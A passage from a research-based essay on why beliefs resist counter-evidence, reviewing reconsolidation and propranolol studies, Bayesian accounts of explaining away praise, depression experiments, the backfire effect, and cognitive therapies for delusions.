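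Alexander also suggests why minds might work this way. When he returned to America after living in Japan, he dropped his Japanese habits without effort, except that he kept bowing when people handed him things. This separation between what he had learned in one country and how he behaved in the other was useful, but the same separation is a problem when what someone learned from an angry parent no longer applies.

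Alexander and Grodniewicz largely agree about why evidence fails to spread, but Ecker's claim that the old belief can be erased is harder to reconcile with Grodniewicz's view. If Richard holds copies of the belief in many fragments, rewriting the copy connected with meetings might leave him just as afraid to speak at a family dinner.

### Does rewriting work in people?

The best-known human experiment seemed to show that it does, without drugs. Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, taught volunteers to fear a coloured square by sometimes following it with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day, everyone saw the square repeatedly without shocks. One group had seen it once as a reminder ten minutes earlier, another had seen it six hours earlier, and a third had received no reminder. A day later, fear (measured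 by how much people's skin sweated) had returned in every group except the one reminded ten minutes beforehand. When the researchers retested some of the volunteers a year later, that group still seemed protected.

Later attempts to get similar results had mixed success. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) then repeated the main part of the experiment as closely as possible, with 124 people instead of the original 42. The reminder made no difference to whether fear returned.

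They also found that Schiller and colleagues, who had reported excluding six people from the original study, had really excluded about half of those who enrolled, partly based on judgment calls made after seeing some of the participants' data. *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020), an editorial in the journal that published the replication, describes a reanalysis of the original data. The results resembled the published ones only when the researchers made exactly the same exclusions, and even then one of the crucial differences was not statistically reliable. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect. This doesn't discredit the other studies, and a 2016 meta-analysis found a small to moderate benefit in humans, although the smaller studies tended to show larger effects.

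Other researchers have tried to weaken fear memories with propranolol, a common heart drug that may interfere with reconsolidation. Soeter and Kindt gave it to people with a fear of spiders who had just spent two minutes near a tarantula. These people soon became willing to approach spiders, but they didn't report less fear until the researchers asked again three months later. People who took a placebo, or took propranolol without seeing the tarantula, didn't improve. If this is right, behaviour can change before belief, the reverse of what the cognitive model would lead us to expect.

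Kindt's group later tested the treatment on 69 people with a diagnosed phobia (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025, *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*). The researchers asked them to stand half a metre from an open terrarium holding a tarantula, then gave them propranolol or a placebo. In the short term both groups improved, and propranolol was no better than the placebo. Over the following year, people who had taken propranolol and met spiders again two days later were less fearful and avoided tarantulas less than the placebo group. Those who took the drug but didn't meet spiders again in the laboratory for four weeks had no such advantage.

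Peters and colleagues suggest that an early second meeting lets people notice that they can now cope, and revise beliefs such as "I must run away". This is plausible, and would make conscious belief revision an important part of the treatment. But the groups had only about 23 people each, and the researchers didn't find the immediate advantage over placebo that they had predicted.

Other results with propranolol have been discouraging. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, failed to replicate an earlier finding from Kindt's laboratory, though they warn that the result is hard to interpret. Gerlicher, Verweij and Kindt (2022), in *Better, worse, or different than expected*, found that the drug didn't reduce fear after either of two kinds of surprising reminder. In the *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety*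 trial, patients who took propranolol during the treatment they feared became no less anxious than those on a placebo. Meta-analyses conflict, but Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022), in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo*, found no benefit for traumatic memories.

Supporters can reply that these reminders failed to make the memory unstable, so the drug had nothing to disrupt. That may be true, but this is hard to check because researchers mostly judge whether a memory became unstable by whether the fear later disappeared.

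None of these experiments tested a method like the one Richard's therapist used, or a belief as general as "I'm incompetent". So reconsolidation may occur in people, but we don't know whether therapists can use it to rewrite core beliefs. In *Reconsolidation versus retrieval competition*, a reply to Lane and colleagues, Brewin says it is premature to explain therapy by reconsolidation and finds retrieval competition more plausible. His caution seems right, especially since retrieval competition can explain why old fears return after successful treatment.

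### What a therapist might do differently

Most of these accounts suggest that a client who already rejects an old belief when calm will gain little from discussing more evidence while calm. One alternative is to collect evidence in the feared situation. For example, John might predict that Jill will threaten to leave if he tells her about something that annoys him, and then test this by telling her. Dowd recommends using behavioural experiments like this as much as possible, because he thinks they are more likely than discussion to change what people learned without words. He cites a 1983 study of depression he co-authored, in which therapists got better results when they used behavioural methods before cognitive ones than after them.

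But what people learn from experience can be as tied to its setting as what they learn from argument. Extinction is learning from experience, and its effects often fail to carry over to a new place. John would therefore need to try his experiment in several kinds of disagreement, including some when he is tired or already angry. Dowd stresses repetition because people quickly forget ideas that conflict with their old assumptions.

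Therapists can also bring some of the emotion into the session. John could picture his last quarrel with Jill until he begins to feel tense, and then consider how she has treated him over the years. Lane and colleagues describe two-chair work, in which a client speaks for each side of an inner conflict in turn and feels the emotions of both. They recommend a moderate level of emotion. Grodniewicz agrees that role-play may activate more fragments during a session, but doubts that it could activate them all.

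Grodniewicz would rather rely on therapies such as acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). John would learn to notice the thought "She's just like the others" and stay in the conversation without disputing it, so he wouldn't need to correct every copy of the belief. But accepting the thought wouldn't help him learn whether it is true. If Jill really were untrustworthy, he would need to look at the evidence to find out. Grodniewicz concedes in a footnote that skills and habits may be fragmented too. If they are, John might be able to accept his thoughts in therapy but not in a quarrel.

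These methods are meant for people who already feel torn. Richard could say that he knew people wouldn't hate him for speaking but that he couldn't make himself do it. Alexander says he has never heard anyone admit that climate change is real but say they somehow can't vote for measures against it. People who reject climate science usually think the evidence is on their side.

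## Why do some beliefs survive strong counter-evidence?

People who reject climate science have usually heard that most climate scientists disagree with them. If they assume the scientists distort their results, the disagreement needn't trouble them. Ruth does something similar when a colleague praises her work and she thinks, "He's only being kind." Her explanation is an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that can explain away counter-evidence and so protect the main belief. A simple probability calculation shows how well this can work, even for someone who reasons correctly.

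### One compliment, with and without an excuse

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a person should have in a belief after seeing new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 90% sure of a belief has odds of 9 to 1, because they think it nine times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ its probability if the belief is false)*

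Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that she is incompetent. She thinks a colleague would praise her latest report with probability 0.9 if she were competent, but only 0.1 if she weren't. He praises it. Her odds of being incompetent were 9 to 1, and she should multiply them by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, which makes them even. She should now be 50% sure that she is incompetent, and a second compliment should bring her down to 10%.

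Now suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance that this colleague is only being kind, in which case he would praise her with probability 0.9 however bad her work was. The probability of praise if she is incompetent is then the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5. The praise lowers her odds of being incompetent from 9:1 to 5:1, so her confidence that she is incompetent falls only from 90% to about 83%.

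His second compliment barely lowers her confidence that she is incompetent, to about 82%, because the first made the excuse more plausible. If she is incompetent, the chance that he is only being kind has risen from 50% to 90%, so she would expect more praise from him anyway. However often he praises her, her confidence will never fall below 81.8%. His praise can rule out that she is incompetent and he is honest, but not that she is incompetent and he is kind. She began by giving each of these possibilities 45%, and being competent 10%. Ruling out the first leaves odds of 45 to 10 that she is incompetent, which is 81.8%.

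Praise from several people is harder to explain away, provided Ruth judges each person's motives separately:

| Compliments received | No excuse | All from one colleague, who may be kind | Each from a different colleague, who may be kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 10% | 82% | 74% |
| 3 | 1% | 82% | 61% |
| 4 | under 1% | 82% | 46% |

If she decides instead that people in general are kind, a single excuse covers everyone and she is back in the third column.

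Ruth's therapist could directly challenge her excuse that her colleague is just being kind. If she thought there was only a 5% chance of that, his repeated praise could lower her belief that she is incompetent to about 31%. The therapist could also look for evidence that kindness doesn't explain. Her director gave her the department's largest account, which even a kind man would be unlikely to give to an accountant he thought incompetent. If she is nine times as likely to be given the account if she is competent, this evidence lowers her belief from 82% to about a third.

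### Which belief should take the blame?

Scientists protect theories in the same way, sometimes with good results. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, recalls that the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams showed that an unseen planet could explain the irregularities, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. But the fault lay in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

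The physicist Pierre Duhem had argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the experiment can't show which. Gershman, a psychologist, answers that probability theory divides the blame. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for evidence that rules out a main belief *h* and an auxiliary *a* both being true:

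*P(h after the evidence) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) ÷ (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))*

For Ruth, *h* is "I'm incompetent", with a probability of 0.9, and *a* is "he praises only good work", with a probability of 0.5. The formula gives 0.818, and his praise can never lower her confidence in *h* below that. In general, the surer people are of the main belief compared with the auxiliary, the more of the blame they put on the auxiliary, and they can do this without wishful thinking.

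Philosophers often object to auxiliary hypotheses invented just to save a theory, and call them ad hoc. On Gershman's account, the label means only that the hypothesis was improbable beforehand but would explain the evidence very well if true. The hypotheses that Neptune and Vulcan existed both fit this description.

Gershman's argument works only if people favour a few strong explanations over many weak ones, or over plain chance. There is some evidence that they do. In a 2006 study, when a cause worked only some of the time, four-year-olds inferred that something hidden was blocking it. But Gershman claims only that a perfectly rational person could resist evidence in this way. He regards it as an open question whether real people are rational when they do so.

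Logicians have a different account of which beliefs a person should give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the best-known theory to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson added epistemic entrenchment, which ranks a person's beliefs by how reluctant they should be to give each one up. When new information contradicts their beliefs, they should drop the least entrenched ones that will remove the contradiction and keep as many of the others as they can. If one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because nobody can consistently drop the second and keep the first.

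Suppose Ruth, an accountant, believes that she is incompetent, that incompetent accountants don't produce good work, and that her colleague praises only good work. When he praises her work, she has to give up one of these beliefs. If her belief about her colleague is the least entrenched, she drops it and continues to believe that she is incompetent.

Elementary arithmetic is highly entrenched in this sense for most people, and should be. Ruth's belief, by contrast, counts as entrenched because it has outlasted good evidence against it. The logical theory describes how to revise beliefs given a ranking, but not whether the ranking is a good one. In its original form, it also doesn't determine how the ranking should change afterwards, so it leaves out how Ruth's excuse grew stronger each time she used it.

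### Explaining away good news in depression

The psychologists Tobias Kube and Winfried Rief call this kind of discounting cognitive immunisation when it follows an unexpected experience. A depressed student who passes an exam she was sure she would fail might decide that anyone could have passed it, and go on expecting to fail. In two 2019 studies, one of students with mild symptoms and one of patients with major depression, they and their colleagues found that people revised low expectations more when the researchers made good feedback harder to dismiss.

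Later experiments have mostly not supported this. In *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs*, Kube and Glombiewski (2021) gave people from non-clinical samples false feedback on a test. The feedback was unexpectedly bad in two experiments (99 and 93 people) and unexpectedly good in a third (118). Some participants then read that the test was valid and others that it was worthless. Everyone revised their expectations in line with the feedback and, surprisingly, what they had read about the test made no difference.

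Houben, Rief and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating the Value of Positive Feedback Does Not Influence Expectation Change*, repeated the experiment with 139 hospital patients who had major depression. The patients expected a very difficult test. They judged what other people had felt in twelve situations, such as being about to give birth. The researchers told them all, whatever their answers, that they were in the top 15%. One group then read that the test was reliable and predicted success in work and relationships, and another read that it was unreliable and predicted nothing. Of the two control groups, one imagined unrelated scenes and the other waited.

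| After the good feedback, patients... | How far they dismissed it (6 to 42) | Rise in general expectations (on a scale from 2 to 14) |
|---|---|---|
| read that the test was valid | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| read that the test was worthless | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| imagined unrelated scenes | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| waited | 24.8 | 1.6 |

Patients who read that the test was valid dismissed the feedback less than either control group did. But they didn't raise their expectations reliably more, though they should have if dismissing good news kept their expectations low. Houben and colleagues suspect that the texts were too hard for severely depressed people to follow. They also suggest that a patient who is sure she will fail may distrust the text about the test as well as her result. These explanations may account for why patients who read that the test was worthless didn't dismiss its feedback more, but not for why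 those who read that it was valid dismissed the feedback less without raising their expectations reliably more.

The "general expectations" in the table were about unfamiliar tasks of any kind. Patients raised their expectations for similar tests by about 2.6 points on average, roughly twice the rise in their general expectations. This looks like the local change that Grodniewicz worries about, but the study had no group that received no feedback, so we can't tell how much of either rise the positive feedback caused.

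In a second experiment, 156 outpatients watched videos of four amateur actors playing people who described their depression and then how therapy had helped (Kube, Rapo and colleagues, 2025, *Differences between persistent and episodic depression in processing novel positive information*). To make the stories harder to dismiss, the researchers asked one group to note similarities between themselves and the speakers. They asked another group to note differences, which makes it easy to think "that worked for her, but I'm not like her".

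Patients whose depression came in episodes raised their expectations of therapy by 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and those with persistent depression raised theirs by 0.22. The gap was clearest among patients who had looked for differences. In that group, those with persistent depression hardly changed their expectations. However, a direct statistical test didn't confirm that the instructions affected the size of this gap. Patients with persistent depression also didn't score higher on a questionnaire about dismissing the stories.

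*On the revision of negative expectations in people with depressive symptoms*, a summary of both experiments by the German research funder DFG, reports that neither found an overall difference between the conditions in how far patients revised their expectations of their performance or their future. People clearly do explain away good news, but these experiments give little evidence that this is the main reason depressed people's expectations stay low.

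### Can reassuring evidence make a belief stronger?

Ruth's excuse limited how much she learned from praise, but praise never made her surer that she was incompetent. By Bayes' rule, it could do that only if she thought people were more likely to praise incompetent accountants than competent ones. Yet some people seem to become more convinced of their fears after a reassuring experience.

Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior. A prior is how confident someone is in a belief before they see the evidence. Suppose a man who is terrified of dogs spends an hour with a friendly one. When it bounds over to be stroked, he sees a vicious lunge, and when it whines for attention, he hears a growl. He leaves with what feels like more evidence that dogs are dangerous, so the next dog will seem even worse. Alexander thinks this can happen without emotion, but that terror makes it worse by making people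 take in less of what is in front of them.

The man's mistake is to count his fear twice. It is reasonable for his expectations to affect how he interprets an ambiguous movement. But if he would have seen a lunge whatever the dog did, seeing one is no evidence about the dog and shouldn't make him more afraid. Gradual exposure may help partly because he can look at a photograph of a dog calmly enough to notice that nothing bad happens. Since many people overcome phobias this way, their priors can't have been completely trapped. Alexander himself suspects that enough evidence would shift a trapped prior, but that an ordinary person is unlikely to encounter that much.

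### The death penalty experiment

Alexander thinks political convictions can become trapped too, and cites a 1979 experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. They varied which research method went with which result, so neither side could be responding to a real difference in quality. Each side still found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted, a pattern known as biased assimilation. After reading both studies, each side also reported that its beliefs had become stronger.

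Gershman describes a Bayesian explanation, published by Jern and colleagues in 2014, for this behaviour, which psychologists had long taken as proof of irrationality. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty already suspects that criminologists distort their findings to discredit it. A study that finds no deterrent effect may increase her suspicion. She should then give less weight to every earlier study that had lowered her confidence, and she may end up surer than before. An opponent with the reverse suspicion would move the other way. The tobacco industry encouraged this reasoning for years by trying to discredit smoking research as a whole.

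This shows that reasonable people could have responded as the participants did. To find out whether these participants were being reasonable, researchers would need to know how much bias the participants suspected before they read anything, and whether they had good grounds for suspecting it.

The strengthening of beliefs may also be less common than the experiment's fame suggests. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but they found it in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed, the same kind of measure Lord and colleagues relied on. People can misjudge how much their opinions have changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from those who started neutral and formed an opinion. It reports that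 the first kind of change does occur, but infrequently.

### The backfire effect

In a 2010 study, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and added a correction for some of them. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe in the weapons than those who did not. This became known as the backfire effect, and many people concluded that correcting political falsehoods was dangerous.

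The backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues where they thought backfire was likely. None of the corrections reliably caused it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side. Guess and Coppock (2020) also found no backlash in three survey experiments.

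So counter-evidence usually moves people in the right direction, if only slightly. We would expect this from the calculation about Ruth's excuse, in which her confidence fell only slightly after the second compliment. If you argue with a friend about facts and fail to persuade them, you probably won't leave them more mistaken than before.

### When the evidence disappears

It is harder to find a rational explanation for people who keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. Students tended to do this in a 1975 study by Ross and colleagues, in which they received made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. If a high score had doubled a student's odds of being good at the task, learning that the score was made up should have halved them again. The students didn't need an excuse, because they accepted that the scores meant nothing.

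They probably kept their opinions because, like the firefighter students, they had found other support for them by then. A student who hears that she did well may remember how often friends confide in her and take this as a sign that she is perceptive. When she learns that the score was fake, she stops counting it as evidence but still counts her friends' confiding, because she has forgotten that the score led her to see it that way.

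Ross, Lepper and Hubbard also tried a fuller explanation, which they called process debriefing. They told students that the scores were fake and discussed with them how an impression can outlast its evidence. This was generally enough to remove the false beliefs. A therapist does something similar when she and a client trace how the client learned a belief, though a belief from childhood may be much harder to remove this way.

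### Does a belief have to respond to evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a conviction that no evidence could change would be a belief at all. Grace Helton argued in 2020 that it wouldn't, because people ought to revise a belief when they meet strong evidence against it, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't. So anyone who has a belief must be *able* to revise it in response to evidence.

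Someone can have the capacity to revise a belief but never use it, just as a pianist can be able to play a piece but never finish it because of stage fright. Carolina Flores similarly argues that people whose beliefs resist evidence often still have the capacity to respond to it, but that something such as a strong motive or an odd experience masks that capacity. The excuses people make support her view, because someone whose belief had nothing to do with evidence wouldn't need to explain away a compliment that contradicts it.

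Grodniewicz relies on Eric Mandelbaum's work with Bendaña on stored copies of beliefs, but Mandelbaum sees the mind very differently. He thinks people acquire and change beliefs partly through what he calls a psychological immune system, which protects their sense of who they are. When evidence threatens a belief that is important to this sense of self, the system leads them to defend the belief instead of weighing the evidence. On this view, beliefs that don't respond to evidence are still beliefs, because they guide what people say, infer and do.

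Mandelbaum is right that we shouldn't rule out such states by definition. A man who plans his life around a conviction believes it in every way that matters to his family. But part of Mandelbaum's case rests on belief polarisation, which now looks less common than it once did. Helton's argument also has a weakness, because it depends on the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can. Some philosophers reject this principle for beliefs, and say that a belief can be irrational even if the person who holds it can't change it.

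The difference between Flores and Mandelbaum matters for how to persuade someone. If, as Flores argues, something is masking a person's ability to respond to evidence, it makes sense to identify and address it before offering more. If, as Mandelbaum argues, the person is defending their sense of who they are, the argument may have to leave that intact. But a therapist who helped a frightened client feel safe before discussing the evidence could be following either theory.

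### Reasonable distrust and motivated resistance

Ruth's refusal to believe praise could be sensible. Some managers praise everyone, and someone who has worked for one should learn to ignore their praise. Her refusal could also be motivated: she may resist because believing the praise would have consequences she wants to avoid. Her belief may look equally hard to change in both cases, so we need other ways to tell them apart.

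Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. The extra scrutiny alone proves little about bias, because anyone should look harder at a surprising claim, as an astronomer would at a report of a new planet. A better test is whether a person holds both sides to the same standard. People can check this by asking the question that helped participants in the 1984 death penalty experiment: would I have accepted this evidence if it had pointed the other way? Ruth dismissed her colleague's praise because he might praise anyone, but took her director's eleven comments at face value, although he marks up everybody's drafts. She could defend the difference if people in her office flatter each other but rarely criticise without cause.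 If she has never considered whether they do, her distrust looks selective.

Distrust should also change when the grounds for it change. Dorfman and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Gershman describes, had people choose between two mines that contained gold or rocks. In one version, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and in another, a bandit replaced them with rocks. People learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon version, as they should have, because only the bandit could have planted rocks. They also tended towards optimism overall, so both reason and wishful thinking may have influenced what they learned.

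Avoiding information is stronger evidence of a motive. In another study that Gershman discusses, Eil and Rao asked people to guess how they ranked against other participants in intelligence and looks, then gave them feedback. Those who thought they were near the bottom were willing to pay not to learn their true rank. Someone who merely thought the ranking was unreliable could have ignored it without paying.

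The patients with persistent depression are a harder case. Kube and colleagues point out that many of these patients have already had treatments that didn't work, and may therefore have good reason to doubt a video in which therapy helps someone else. But Kube and colleagues also cite interviews suggesting that depressed people sometimes hold on to negative beliefs to protect themselves from disappointment. A patient could have both reasons and not know which is stronger.

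A therapist could ask such a patient what she would expect to notice by the sixth week if the treatment were helping, and write down her answer. If she predicts better sleep and gets it, but then says that sleep was never the real problem, her change of position is a sign of resistance. A single new explanation might still be right, as the proposal of Neptune was, and the therapist can test it by asking what else she would expect to see if it were true.

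## Can people be reasoned out of delusions?

Delusions are the hardest case for argument because they resist evidence by definition. Halassa, Frank and colleagues (2025) define them as "persistent false beliefs despite contrary evidence" in *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models*. They are typical of psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality in some respect, and of schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic illness. Many are persecutory. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)*, the plan for a new trial, quotes patients who believe that "Someone intends to kill me" or that other people can read their thoughts.

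If the definition is taken strictly, nobody can be reasoned out of a delusion, because anyone who gave up a belief in response to an argument was not deluded. Psychiatrists long held a similar view. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, trace it to Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1913 that delusions differ in kind from normal experience. On that view, argument can't change them. Until the early 1990s, many clinicians also feared that discussing a delusion directly would make it worse.

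Patients are often less certain than the definition implies. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019) reports that about half of people with delusions accept that they might be mistaken, and about a quarter can suggest another explanation for their experiences. Many delusions therefore aren't fixed enough to be ruled out as beliefs, even if some philosophers are right that a conviction no evidence could change isn't a belief.

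People with delusions may still find it harder than others to revise beliefs of any kind. *Belief Revision and Delusions* describes an experiment by Moritz and Woodward in which people watched a picture appear piece by piece. The first fragments of a mermaid, for example, might suggest a fish. As the picture filled in, patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of the wrong answers less than healthy people or other psychiatric patients did. Motive is an unlikely explanation, because the participants had no reason to prefer a wrong answer.

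### How a therapist approaches a delusion

CBT for psychosis grew out of Aaron Beck's treatment for depression. Suppose a patient, Martin, is convinced that his neighbours spy on him. His therapist first asks what it is like to live with this belief. Martin says he keeps his curtains shut all day and lies awake listening, and he would like to sleep. He and the therapist can work towards better sleep while disagreeing about the neighbours.

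Next they list his evidence and start with whatever matters least to him. His strongest evidence is that he has heard his name through the wall, and his weakest is that a blue van sometimes parks opposite. If he decides the van proves nothing, he gives up very little and gets some practice at weighing evidence before they discuss the voice.

The therapist also offers another explanation for the same events. She might suggest that a man who was burgled last year, and has hardly slept since, will tend to hear threats in ordinary noises. Martin can accept this without thinking himself stupid or mad. If she told him he was imagining things, he would feel insulted and still have no explanation for the voice.

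Finally, they test the belief. Martin thinks the neighbours repeat what he says at home, so he could talk loudly on the phone about buying a boat and see whether any of them mentions boats that week. If none does, he might say they are too clever to give themselves away, so the therapist asks him beforehand what he would conclude from their silence.

The psychologists Paul Chadwick and Fergus Lowe tried methods like these in 1990 with six people who had long-standing delusions. In verbal challenge, they questioned the evidence for the delusion, beginning with the least important, and suggested that the person had formed the belief to make sense of puzzling experiences. Then, in reality testing, the person checked a prediction. Five of the six became less sure of their delusions. Chadwick and Lowe started treatment after waits of different lengths, which makes it less likely that the patients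 were just improving with time. The results are good evidence that discussing a delusion can weaken it, but six people are too few to show how often it does.

### Does it work better than other kinds of help?

Mehl and colleagues combined 19 randomised trials that reported on delusions specifically. The advantages below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the other treatment did better.

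| CBT compared with... | Trials | Advantage of CBT | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual care, at the end of therapy | 13 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| usual care, about 47 weeks later | 12 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.35 |
| other therapies, at the end of therapy | 8 | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.44 |
| other therapies, about 34 weeks later | 5 | −0.04 | −0.26 to 0.17 |

Only the first advantage is statistically reliable, and it may be overestimated. Smaller trials tended to report larger benefits, and when Mehl and colleagues adjusted for trials that may have gone unpublished, the estimate fell to 0.14. About fifty trials of CBT for psychosis existed by then, and researchers may have been less likely to report disappointing results for delusions.

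The comparison with other therapies is the most informative about argument, because many patients in the comparison groups received supportive counselling or something similar, in which a therapist listens sympathetically without disputing the delusion. CBT had no clear advantage over such treatments, although there were too few trials to rule out a modest one.

Newer meta-analyses mostly measure a broader set of symptoms or study a different treatment. *Non-Clozapine interventions in treatment-resistant schizophrenia* estimates that CBT reduces positive symptoms, which include hallucinations as well as delusions, by 0.34 standard deviations in people whom medication hasn't helped enough. *Trauma-focused psychological interventions for psychosis* covers therapies that deal with patients' memories of trauma. In six randomised trials, delusions were 0.44 standard deviations milder than in control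 groups at the end of the trial and 0.48 at follow-up. The results varied a good deal between trials, but they suggest that delusions can weaken when therapy focuses on something other than the delusions.

Mehl and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. In four trials, therapists worked on a single factor that might keep a delusion going, such as worry or hasty reasoning, and didn't challenge the delusion itself. The average advantage over usual care in these trials was 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 in the other nine. This difference could be due to chance, but it encouraged researchers to develop more treatments of this kind.

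### Learning to slow down

SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia, the fear that other people intend to harm you. *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm* (Ward, Hardy and colleagues, 2022) describes its eight modules, which a therapist and patient work through together on a touchscreen laptop. The patient's worries appear as large grey bubbles that spin fast, and he adds slower, colourful ones containing safer thoughts. He learns that everyone jumps to conclusions at times, and practises asking whether something could be a coincidence or whether any clues don't fit his fear. A phone app gives him access to his safer thoughts when he is out.

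One patient, Alex, believed that someone from his past was following him and that people were entering his flat. He learned to consider that screams and laughter in the street might come from people having fun. By the end he was much less distressed and less convinced. Ward and colleagues chose his case as an illustration, so it doesn't show what usually happens. They also analysed what 140 patients had typed in. Of these patients, 76% had recorded a safer explanation for a specific worry, but 85% had recorded general coping advice, which isn't an argument against the worry.

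In *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021) tested the therapy with 361 people, about half of whom received it on top of usual care. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the score on a paranoia questionnaire after 24 weeks. The scale runs from 32 to 160, and both groups started at about 105. By week 24 the SlowMo group averaged 82 and the other group 86. After adjustment the difference was 5.3 points, about half of what the trial was designed to detect. That difference could have been chance, so the trial did not show that SlowMo reduced paranoia on its main measure.

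The secondary results were better. Patients who received SlowMo scored 8 points lower than the control group on the same questionnaire at week 12, and lower on its questions about persecution at both times. Interviewers who didn't know which treatment a patient had received also rated delusions as less severe in the SlowMo group. These results matter because most of the paranoia measures favoured the therapy. But the control group had no extra time with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from a psychologist's company and attention.

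SlowMo was supposed to work by improving reasoning. In a standard test of hasty reasoning, people see beads drawn from a hidden jar and decide when they have seen enough to say which jar it is. SlowMo made little difference to how soon patients decided. It did increase belief flexibility, which Ward and Garety define as the capacity to reflect on one's own beliefs, consider alternatives and change one's mind in light of evidence. Patients rated how likely it was that they were mistaken about their delusion. The average rating was about 35 out of 100 in both groups at the start, and after 12 weeks it was 49 with SlowMo and 40 without.

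This change statistically accounted for about 40% of the therapy's benefit at week 12 and 56% at week 24. Reduced worry accounted for about as much, although the therapists hadn't targeted it. The two may overlap, because someone who worries less about being followed may find it easier to accept that nobody is following him.

### Showing people that they are safe

Therapists in the Feeling Safe Programme focus more on building up a competing belief than on disputing the delusion. Martin would choose from modules on sleep, worry, self-confidence and hearing voices. Once these problems had eased, he would drop his usual precautions in situations he feared, for example by opening the curtains in the evening, and find out whether anything bad happened. If nothing did, he would have evidence for the claim "I'm safe here now", which he could accept without first conceding that he had been wrong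 about his neighbours.

Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, compared the programme with befriending in 130 patients who were at least 60% sure of a persecutory delusion. The same psychologists provided both treatments over six months. In befriending, they acted like a good friend, mostly talked about everyday topics, and neither contradicted nor encouraged the delusion. Of the 64 patients offered Feeling Safe, 56 completed the safety module and only one completed the reasoning module.

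| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after 6 months | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction after 12 months | 50% | 59% |
| Conviction below 50% after 6 months | 51% of patients | 35% of patients |

At six months, after adjustment, Feeling Safe had lowered conviction by 10.7 points more than befriending (plausible range 1.6 to 19.8). At 12 months the difference was 8.4 points and could have been due to chance, though delusions were still less severe overall with Feeling Safe. The difference in how many patients fell below 50% conviction could also have been due to chance.

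Freeman and colleagues believe these are the largest effects anyone has achieved with persistent delusions. The advantage over befriending was 11 points on a 100-point scale of conviction, which they report as 0.86 standard deviations. They used the standard deviation at the start, which was small because people had to be fairly sure of their delusion to take part. Ratings varied much more at six months, and the same difference is only about a third of that standard deviation. Both calculations are correct, but 0.86 standard deviations makes the advantage sound more dramatic than 11 points does.

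A third of the patients who received befriending came to doubt their delusion more than they believed it, after six months in which nobody had set out to argue with them. Some might have improved anyway, and the trial had no untreated group to check this against. In a second study, *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions* (Sheffield, 2025), 62 patients received either CBT or befriending for eight weeks, and there were large falls in the severity of delusions across both groups. Regular friendly conversation may itself provide evidence against the belief that other people are dangerous.

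The trial only partly supports the theory behind Feeling Safe. Patients who received the programme felt less vulnerable than those who received befriending, and this difference statistically accounted for nearly all of the programme's extra effect on how strongly they believed their delusions. But they were not reliably more likely to agree that they generally felt safe around other people. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the programme weakened the sense of threat without fully establishing a belief in safety.

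### Less sure or less afraid?

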